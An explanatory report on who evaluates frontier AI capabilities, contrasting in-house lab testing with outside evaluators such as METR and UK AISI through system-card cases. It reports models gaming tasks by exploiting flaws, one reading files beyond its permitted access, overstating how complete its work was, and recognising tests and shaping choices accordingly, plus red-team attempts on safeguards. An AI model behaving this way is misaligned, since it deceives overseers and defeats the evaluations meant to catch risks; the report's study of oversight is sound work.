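# Who tests what AI models can do: the division of work between AI labs and outside evaluators, and the limits of external red-teaming as oversight

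## What is a capability evaluation, and who takes part in one?

A capability evaluation is a test or structured judgement of what an AI model can do. Evaluators of the most advanced models look mostly for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into protected computer systems, or doing AI research with little human help. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run most of the tests themselves. Non-profit groups, government institutes and hired specialists run others, and some also assess the developers' own testing.

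Miranda Bogen remarks in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), distinguished evaluations from benchmarks in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. A benchmark is usually just a set of questions that yields a score. To design an evaluation, her team starts from a specific scenario in which something goes badly wrong and works backwards to a measurement that is as informative as possible about it. The evaluation also includes a protocol for running the measurement properly and an estimate of how much assurance a given result provides.

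### One question, five jobs

When Anthropic published its test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it had to say whether the model could do the work of an AI researcher. The two names refer to a single model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's answer appears in its *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Answering the question takes five jobs: describing the threat, building tests, running them so that the model shows its full ability, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do.

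Anthropic describes the threat as an AI system that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI research and weapons development, where fast progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, calls describing a threat in this way risk modelling. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that the institute cannot translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

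Developers then write thresholds into a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines these frameworks as risk management policies that typically focus on catastrophes. The thresholds separate capability tiers, which are levels of ability that require stated safeguards. For example, Anthropic has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can conduct whole operations by itself and develop new means of attack.

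Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) has revised many times since the first version, a model meets the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. For the second criterion, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In a survey that Anthropic published the same month, its technical staff put their productivity with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly four times what it would be without AI, while the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Taken at face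 value, those figures put the model over the threshold if the measure is productivity and under it if the measure is progress in capabilities. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

Next, someone must turn the threat into tasks that a computer can run. Barnes described how evaluators start with the real-world harm, identify the activities it would involve, design a task they can code and repeat, and finally produce shorter, cheaper tasks in larger numbers. Each step loses some realism. The most realistic test might occupy a model for several weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Comparisons with people are also noisy. A research engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

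Anthropic built one of its tests, CoBench, from problems its own engineers had solved. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of one of these problems. A second model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the same model on more general tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Sunlight, requires open-ended research and a written report, and a third tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

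When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought the ability out. Elicitation means getting a model to show all it can do, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It can also be hard to tell effort from ability. On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this sort of work. The company gave as one possible explanation that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

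Test results have become harder to interpret because evaluators are running out of tests that are difficult enough. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the difficulty of measurement as a general trend.

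Both organisations therefore relied on softer evidence. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily use of Mythos 5.1. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored key instructions. METR found that it did much better than Opus 5 on the speedrun, which gives constant, objective feedback, but performed below expert level on the two tasks that demand the most judgement. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for tasks like the speedrun. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) was again uncertain about the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI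 research.

The developer decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic determined in September that Mythos 5.1 had not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to keep specific protections in place once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap.

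Anthropic makes its broader case in risk reports, which argue, with evidence, how much risk all of its models pose at a given date. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misaligned models alone rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Outsiders can dispute such a case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) more bluntly called the November decision on Mythos 5.2 wrong. He thought most such determinations were good decisions, but described them as "a function of vibes" once the data has been gathered. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing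 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Open-ended probing and standardised tests

In external red-teaming, people from outside the developer probe a model open-endedly for dangerous abilities or failures. In a standardised evaluation, a team runs a prepared set of tasks in much the same way on each model. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman gave rough estimates of the hours involved in each on his blog, AI Lab Watch. In red-teaming, he wrote, several experts in a field such as bioengineering each spend about 10 hours trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. In a standardised evaluation, specialists in elicitation run test suites that took about 10,000 hours to develop. His figures compare time spent probing one model with time spent building tests that can be used on many. He argued that developers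 who had arranged red-teaming could not offer it as a substitute for standardised evaluation.

Automated tests can't replace expert red-teaming either. UK AISI values red-teaming for its depth and its resemblance to natural use, but notes that it covers fewer areas and that testers usually try each scenario only once. Automated tests cover far more areas but don't reflect how people use a model, so the institute advises against making strong claims based on them alone. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, where human experts had averaged 0.22. But red-teamers working with a version of the same model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. A user without the relevant training might have carried those errors forward.

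### The organisations involved

Developers' own teams do most of the work of evaluating capabilities. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and the safeguards against them, and third parties complement that work.

Most independent testing groups are non-profits, and they specialise. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, including AI research. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and those companies have also given it free access to models. Apollo Research is known for tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its operators do not share. SecureBio works on biological risks and helped develop several of the virology tests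 Anthropic uses. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

UK AISI, a government institute originally called the AI Safety Institute, has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government institutes can draw on national security expertise that a private tester may lack, including knowledge of who might misuse a model and how.

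Developers also bring in outside expertise for particular tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five PhD biologists with language-model specialists to see whether such teams could match world-leading experts in planning a defence against an engineered crop disease. The consultancy Deloitte and the research contractor Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, contributed an RNA sequence design problem that 57 people had attempted since 2018. Anthropic ran the model on the problem and sent the output to Dyno, whose staff graded it with the rubric they had used for the human candidates.

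### Producing facts, judging evidence

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed dividing the checks that organisations provide into two kinds: fact generation, which means producing new evidence about a model or company, and evidence analysis, which means judging what existing evidence shows about risk. He classifies the dangerous-capability evaluations by METR and UK AISI as fact generation, along with CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. His examples of evidence analysis include METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Redwood's review of how OpenAI had trained its models' written reasoning.

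Shlegeris thinks that the two tasks call for different skills and that one organisation need not do both. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts that matter when the risks are greatest, with the companies reporting the rest. If so, much depends on how well outsiders can judge evidence they did not collect. They can at least find faults in it, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

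In practice, a single engagement often mixes testing with evidence analysis. Anthropic's system card lists METR's work on Mythos 5.1 under external testing, and METR did run its own tasks over ten business days. But the assessment was mostly evidence analysis, because METR based it primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

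### Three conditions for oversight

Oversight is scrutiny by a party that can obtain the facts, judge them against a standard, and make its judgement affect what happens. Outside evaluators can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. They may learn a great deal, particularly as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, documents and staff. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

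A standard to judge a model against is harder to find. UK AISI considered the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and METR said its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. As for consequences, Anthropic reports that external testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but Anthropic still makes those decisions. In 2024, Stein-Perlman thought a lab was unlikely to commit to holding back a model until a meaningful outside evaluation showed it to be safe, unless regulation required it.

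## How much of the work do outside parties do now?

At Anthropic, outside parties help write many of the capability tests but run very few. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 allows a fairly exact count. Its chapters on chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cyberattacks present 16 sources of evidence about what the model can do. Anthropic produced 13 of these alone and two with outside parties, and METR produced the other.

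This count treats each named test as one source, whether it took an afternoon or two weeks, so it shows how often outsiders appear in the evidence, not how much they worked. It also excludes tests of safeguards, which measure how well a developer can block misuse rather than what the underlying model can do.

| Area | Sources of evidence | What outsiders did | Access and time stated | Part in the tier decision |
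|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 7 (5 in-house, 2 shared) | Helped to develop all five in-house tests, joined the expert red-teaming, and ran a planning exercise with Anthropic | Mostly an earlier version without safeguards, with web search and research tools; 16 hours for the planning exercise | Participants' accounts of the model's weaknesses supplied the main reasons |
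| AI research | 5 (4 in-house, 1 outside) | METR tested the model and assessed information from Anthropic | Remote access with visible reasoning for 10 business days; benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but not one of its two stated grounds |
| Cyberattacks | 4 (all in-house) | Built or helped to build three of the tests | None | None |

### Who did what on Mythos 5.1

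Outside parties contributed to all seven of the chemical and biological evaluations. SecureBio helped develop three: the long virology tasks, the virology test with images, and a test involving gene synthesis companies' screening of orders. Dyno supplied two more, the RNA problem and a task about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Anthropic ran all five. Dyno's contribution would be hard for a developer to replace because Dyno has never published the sequences or the objectives, so Anthropic can be confident that they were not in the model's training data.

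Anthropic still chooses which outside tests to keep. It plans to drop SecureBio's screening test from future cards because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

The two shared exercises mattered more to the tier decision. In the crop-disease exercise, independent experts graded the plans from teams with plant pathologists slightly higher than those from teams of general microbiologists, but could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic adopted that interpretation. The expert red-teaming drew on panels from inside and outside the company, and Anthropic's science fellows took part for the first time.

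Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the biological risk of a model as capable as Mythos 5.1. Its upper tier, CB-2, covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 mainly because of weaknesses that participants described, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. Outside experts contributed directly to the decision, but Anthropic chose the panels, combined their reports with those of its own staff and drew the conclusion.

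METR's part in the assessment of AI research was more separate and carried less weight. Anthropic had four sources of its own: its staff's daily use of the model, the CoBench test, an index that combines many benchmark scores, and internal measures of how fast its research is moving. It based its conclusion on its staff's experience with the model and on the absence of a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in the index and the internal measures. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with this conclusion, but its stated reasoning did not depend on them.

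METR quoted Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's work, but considered it out of scope to assess how Anthropic had calculated them. METR (2026) published the same findings on its own website and noted that it had done the work under an unpaid agreement.

No outside party tested Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as far as Anthropic reports in that chapter. Outsiders did do much of the work of building the tests. The researchers Lee and Brumley wrote ExploitBench. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, developed ExploitGym with collaborators including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on a test that uses an old version of Firefox. But Anthropic ran all of these tests, and on ExploitGym the model being tested also judged whether its own solutions had used the intended flaw.

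An outside test would have been especially useful here, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 while acknowledging that it was getting closer to Tier 2. Anthropic kept the lower tier mainly because it had not yet seen the model develop new means of attack. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, so that test can measure almost no further improvement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, its evidence included outside tests by UK AISI on a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

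Anthropic also has tiers for harmful manipulation. In its own test, a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with the upper tier. Anthropic declined to draw a conclusion because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated rather than human.

Outsiders did much more of the work on safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours trying to get past the cyber protections on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on tasks it had designed independently. None of the three got Fable 5.1 to produce a working exploit by itself. These results help determine whether Anthropic can safely release a model, but they cannot show which tier the model belongs in.

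Outside testing can also turn up things nobody was looking for. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the card.

### Four assessments in five months

METR published assessments of four Anthropic models between June 9 and November 9, 2026, each prepared before the model's release. The amount of testing varied considerably. In June, METR ran its own software tasks on Mythos 5 and received little other information about the model's abilities. In September, it assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. It tried to determine whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company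 was developing the model.

The June assessment shows that an outside finding that supports the developer may not be very independent. METR's tests did not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic suggested to METR that this reading was correct. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic then cited METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion that the model remained well below its human engineers. Part of METR's contribution was therefore a second reading of Anthropic's evidence, which is useful but gives weaker support than a test that could have contradicted the company.

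METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. It had access through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept working on the model afterwards. METR thought this version was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, based mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

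By the time the summary appeared, METR had better evidence and directed readers to its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. Anthropic printed METR's earlier, less informed findings in section 2.3.6 of the system card.

The biological exercises had also grown by November. Passages of the 5.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes describe two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In September, only nine people had answered a similar question. Mowshowitz also lists a section on testing by UK AISI, which appears with the alignment results rather than the cyber tests.

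System cards probably understate how much work government institutes do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends it had observed, combines results from two years of tests in areas critical to national security and public safety. Anyone counting outside evaluations from developers' documents alone would miss tests reported only in combined analyses like this one.

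### OpenAI and the Critical rating

In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). The evidence OpenAI gave before the release included an internal benchmark and expert-led assessments.

In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside partners who would run the riskier tests. The need for such controls may limit who can do this work, because testing a model with dangerous cyber abilities requires a secure facility, and a small non-profit may not have one.

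External testers also tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI cites their tests and its own as evidence that Astra resists such attempts better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outside check on capability probably matters more when a developer keeps a model below a threshold than when it gives the model the highest rating. The highest rating brings burdens, such as the tighter limits that OpenAI placed on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so a company has less reason to assign it wrongly. The company may still gain some publicity from announcing that a model is dangerously capable. A lower rating avoids those burdens, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in a lower tier for cybersecurity without citing an outside capability test.

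### What the cards leave unstated

The September card reports that Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on its work and gives the number of days METR had. It does not include how long the outside biology and chemistry experts worked, or how their ratings compared with those of Anthropic's staff. These omissions matter because the experts' reports, unlike Trajectory Labs' work, influenced a tier decision.

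In the chapters on capability tiers, Anthropic gives no example of an outside result that changed a determination, so readers can't tell whether outsiders sometimes change the outcome or always confirm it.

The standard itself is often unclear. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 tier, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, outside scientists can measure carefully and still not know whether their result should change the tier. The evidence on AI research is also incomplete because Anthropic has removed many of its indicators of acceleration from the public version of its risk report as too sensitive.

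Readers also need to know whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines this problem in the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, a second model judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness, but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. The criticism concerns alignment tests, where a model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching. In capability tests, the worry is that a model might hold back. Outsiders who receive only the published scores cannot correct for either effect.

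The word "tester" can refer to people who try a product before its general release, who may give useful feedback but don't necessarily evaluate dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, for example, mentions testers who found that the model communicates more clearly than its predecessors, and OpenAI initially planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

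### How the split arose

Developers have only recently begun to involve outsiders regularly. In early 2023, OpenAI gave ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, access to several early versions of GPT-4. The team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out an ability) and never received the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the limits the team had observed in the earlier ones.

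Some people thought this work was an audit. In 2024, METR publicly clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or provided meaningful oversight. It described its early work with developers as informal pilots and research collaborations. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to disclose its findings outside the company, and nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release the model.

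Even this limited access then became rare. In 2024, Stein-Perlman surveyed the public information and found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before deployment. Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access that he considered minimal. METR's four assessments of Anthropic models in five months are a large change from that. METR can now publish its conclusions, and Anthropic prints them in the system card.

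By 2025, OpenAI had sorted its external testing into three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model with its own methods. In a methodology review, outsiders assess how OpenAI designed and ran its tests, as they did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In expert probing, subject experts use the model directly and give a structured judgement of what it can do.

Under these categories, METR's tasks in Anthropic's September card were a small independent evaluation, and the outside biologists and chemists did expert probing. But most of the evidence came from the 13 in-house sources, which would call for a methodology review, and Anthropic reports no such review of them in the three chapters. METR has examined some of the company's reasoning in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and evaluators working inside the company have begun to examine the underlying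 data. Neither is the same as having an outsider check each test before Anthropic uses it to choose a tier.

Developers' safety frameworks do not promise much more. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks. One of their 65 criteria was whether third parties vet a company's test protocols. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure written commitments across all of risk management, so a company could score badly and still work closely with outside testers, though it could also end that work without breaking a promise.

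Legal duties have started to make that harder. Anthropic now uses external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

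## Which parts of the work belong inside the lab and which outside?

Anthropic produced 13 of the 16 sources of evidence on Mythos 5.1 by itself. Whether that is a weakness or a sensible division of labour depends partly on which of the five jobs is at issue: describing the threat, building tests, running them, interpreting the results, or deciding what to do. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* summarises work by Miranda Bogen's team, which sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence. The team found that each method involves a trade-off between access and credibility, since people closer to a developer see more but are harder to believe.

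### What developers do better

Some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model itself to find out whether, in the worst case, a malicious user could raise it to the High level in biology or cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), experiments on this scale take infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major labs, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating them. Over several weeks it shared records of its test runs and details of the training. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The obstacle was partly money and timing, though, because any group with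 enough computing power and skill could run the experiment once the weights were public.

Developers also have an advantage in elicitation. A model working on a long task depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks information and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available. Performance also depends on how much text the model can process. When UK AISI raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on its cyber range improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An outside evaluator with a basic harness and a low token limit could badly underestimate a model's abilities.

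Developers can share much of this knowledge, however. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. Some early evidence also suggests that a small outside team can elicit a model's capabilities reasonably well. Before GPT-4's release, METR forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than METR's own testers had. Barnes told Filan that the public's gains were at the low end of the forecasts. That result comes from one model in 2023, and it is weak evidence about agents that work for days.

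Timing also seems to favour testing by developers. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Barnes argued that the period just before release is not necessarily the best time to test, because a finished model can already be stolen or misused by staff, and a company that has spent a fortune on it will find it hard not to use it internally. Barnes said a developer should measure its most capable existing model before starting a large training run, estimate how far that model is from each threshold, and perhaps check again partway through.

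Only people with continuous access can test on that schedule, but Barnes did not conclude that outsiders should stay away. She worried about a growing gap between the models labs have internally and the models anyone has meaningfully overseen. She suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release. Outside experts can at least examine a released model and raise the alarm, and the company can withdraw it.

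Outside capacity is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that probably a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of the most advanced models, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. This is mostly a present limit, since money can expand capacity. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Each organisation that receives sensitive access also adds a security risk.

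### Three functions for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. It describes three functions for outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work within the developer's own framework. They can do this in several ways:

- **Replication** means running the developer's tests again, usually those with surprising or safety-critical results or with scores near a threshold. It can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the wording of a prompt. It requires a nearly identical model and thorough documentation, which outsiders often cannot get.
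- **Methodology review** examines the design of a test. A reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. This cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.
- **Holistic review** follows the argument from the results to the conclusion about safety. Reviewers look for circular reasoning, selective use of data, or a failure to find danger that the developer treats as proof of safety. They work from documents, which may describe how a system should operate and not how it does.

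Robustness means testing the developer's claims by other methods. Outsiders may choose their own tests, as METR and Apollo do, or try to defeat the model's safeguards. The Forum thinks we can be more confident in a result when independent parties using different methods agree on it. It also warns that the quality of outside methods varies, and that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a subject such as biology.

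In supplementation, outsiders add expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment but do not usually check it. Most of what SecureBio and Dyno contributed to the Mythos 5.1 evaluations was supplementation, because they helped build tests that Anthropic then ran. Their knowledge probably improved the evidence without making it independent. A long list of partners in a system card can therefore lead readers to overestimate how much outside checking took place.

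The Forum says that developers know their systems best, and this claim has good support. It also says that outside assessment should leave the company's own governance in charge. That needs a separate argument, because knowing the most about a model does not make a company the right judge of whether its risks are acceptable to everyone else.

### Why outsiders might do more

A developer often benefits when an evaluation rates its model's capabilities as low, because it avoids the burdens of a higher tier. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the University of Oxford, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that companies face this conflict of interest when they develop, conduct or interpret evaluations. How much the conflict matters depends partly on the size of the risk and on whether outsiders can verify the work.

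This can affect a result even if nobody cheats. A team with a deadline can stop improving its prompts once the model has failed. The organisation best able to bring out a model's full ability may therefore have the least reason to keep trying.

The size of the effect is hard to know. Frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and how results are interpreted, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. Industry participants in the interview study *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) described relying heavily on internal evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. But OpenAI gave its own model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest cyber rating, which is evidence on the other side. Outside evaluators have interests too, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that one that depends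 on AI companies for business may produce favourable assessments to keep its customers.

Developers also lack some of the knowledge that testing requires. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may have neither the data nor the expertise. But Barnes told Filan that she worried about subject experts who try a model without proper elicitation and conclude that it lacks an ability. Filan suggested that tests of AI research avoid this problem because the subject experts are also experts in the models. A biology test needs both biologists and experts in the models, who seldom work in the same place.

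Finally, different methods catch different errors, which can overstate or understate what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. GPT-5.4's results initially implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and when METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

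Apollo used a different method on GPT-5.5. It led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples did. Someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt the result. OpenAI, which reports both cases, had given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning, so this kind of outside work still depends on the lab's help.

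An older proposal, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), divided the work by subject. It assigned capability tests mainly to developers and described third parties, such as governments and civic groups, as often best placed to evaluate effects on society. It also gave good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities. Without those auditors, companies would be the only ones running the tests on which they benefit from a low score.

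### Barnes and Shlegeris on who should judge

Barnes cares more about who can judge an evaluation than about who runs it. She told Filan that METR's central work was to recommend evaluations and say whether a given one was good, "a core competency that we want to exist outside of labs". At a minimum, she wanted someone who could look at a completed evaluation and tell whether it provided safety. A lab, a government, a new organisation or a supervised commercial firm might do the testing. In other industries, she noted, different people can work out how to measure something, run the tests, such as car crashes, and check the procedures.

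Developers could run nearly every test under this arrangement if they gave the outside judges enough information. But the judges may not stay competent unless they also do some testing themselves. To correct the GPT-5.4 estimate, for instance, METR had to recognise when a model had cheated on a task, which takes experience with how models behave in tests. METR has kept doing both judging and testing. In 2026 it published four reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk, alongside its own tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

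Buck Shlegeris sees less reason to combine producing facts with analysing evidence. He expects companies to supply most of the facts, in which case someone assessing the overall risk will work several steps away from whoever established any particular one. For example, he doesn't think specialists who test a company's security by trying to break in need to work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. He finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat the two as one activity.

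His forecast is probably realistic, given how few outside evaluators there are. However, an analyst who relies on the company's facts can find a bad inference but will struggle to find a false or missing number. Having outsiders gather even a small share of the facts could help a great deal with this if the company did not know in advance which of its figures they would check.

### A biology test and an AI research test

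Thurnherr and colleagues ask a narrower question about who should develop each test, and they describe four options. A government institute can develop a test itself, which protects secrets and gives independence but is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators. It can bring in contractors, which adds expertise but requires coordination. Governments or companies can fund third parties to work independently, which encourages experiments and replication but makes quality harder to control. A company can also develop the test itself, which is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

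The memo's first step in choosing between these routes is to identify who is capable of developing a test, and the second is to decide which of those actors is most suitable. It refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies them to two tests. The biology test, one of the memo's examples, is a study of whether a model helps people work towards a biological weapon using unclassified information. The memo has no example on automated AI research, so the second test is CoBench, which Anthropic built from problems its engineers had already solved.

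| Criterion | Biology study with human participants | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Biologists, few of whom have built such tests | AI engineers who know the company's systems |
| Sensitive information | Probably nothing classified | Company code, logs and internal messages |
| Urgency | Rises as models approach a threshold | High, since Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
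| Incentive to prevent the harm | The public bears most of the harm, so independence matters | The same, and the developer also profits from faster research |
| Access to the model | Little, unless the developer will release the weights | Little for writing the tasks |
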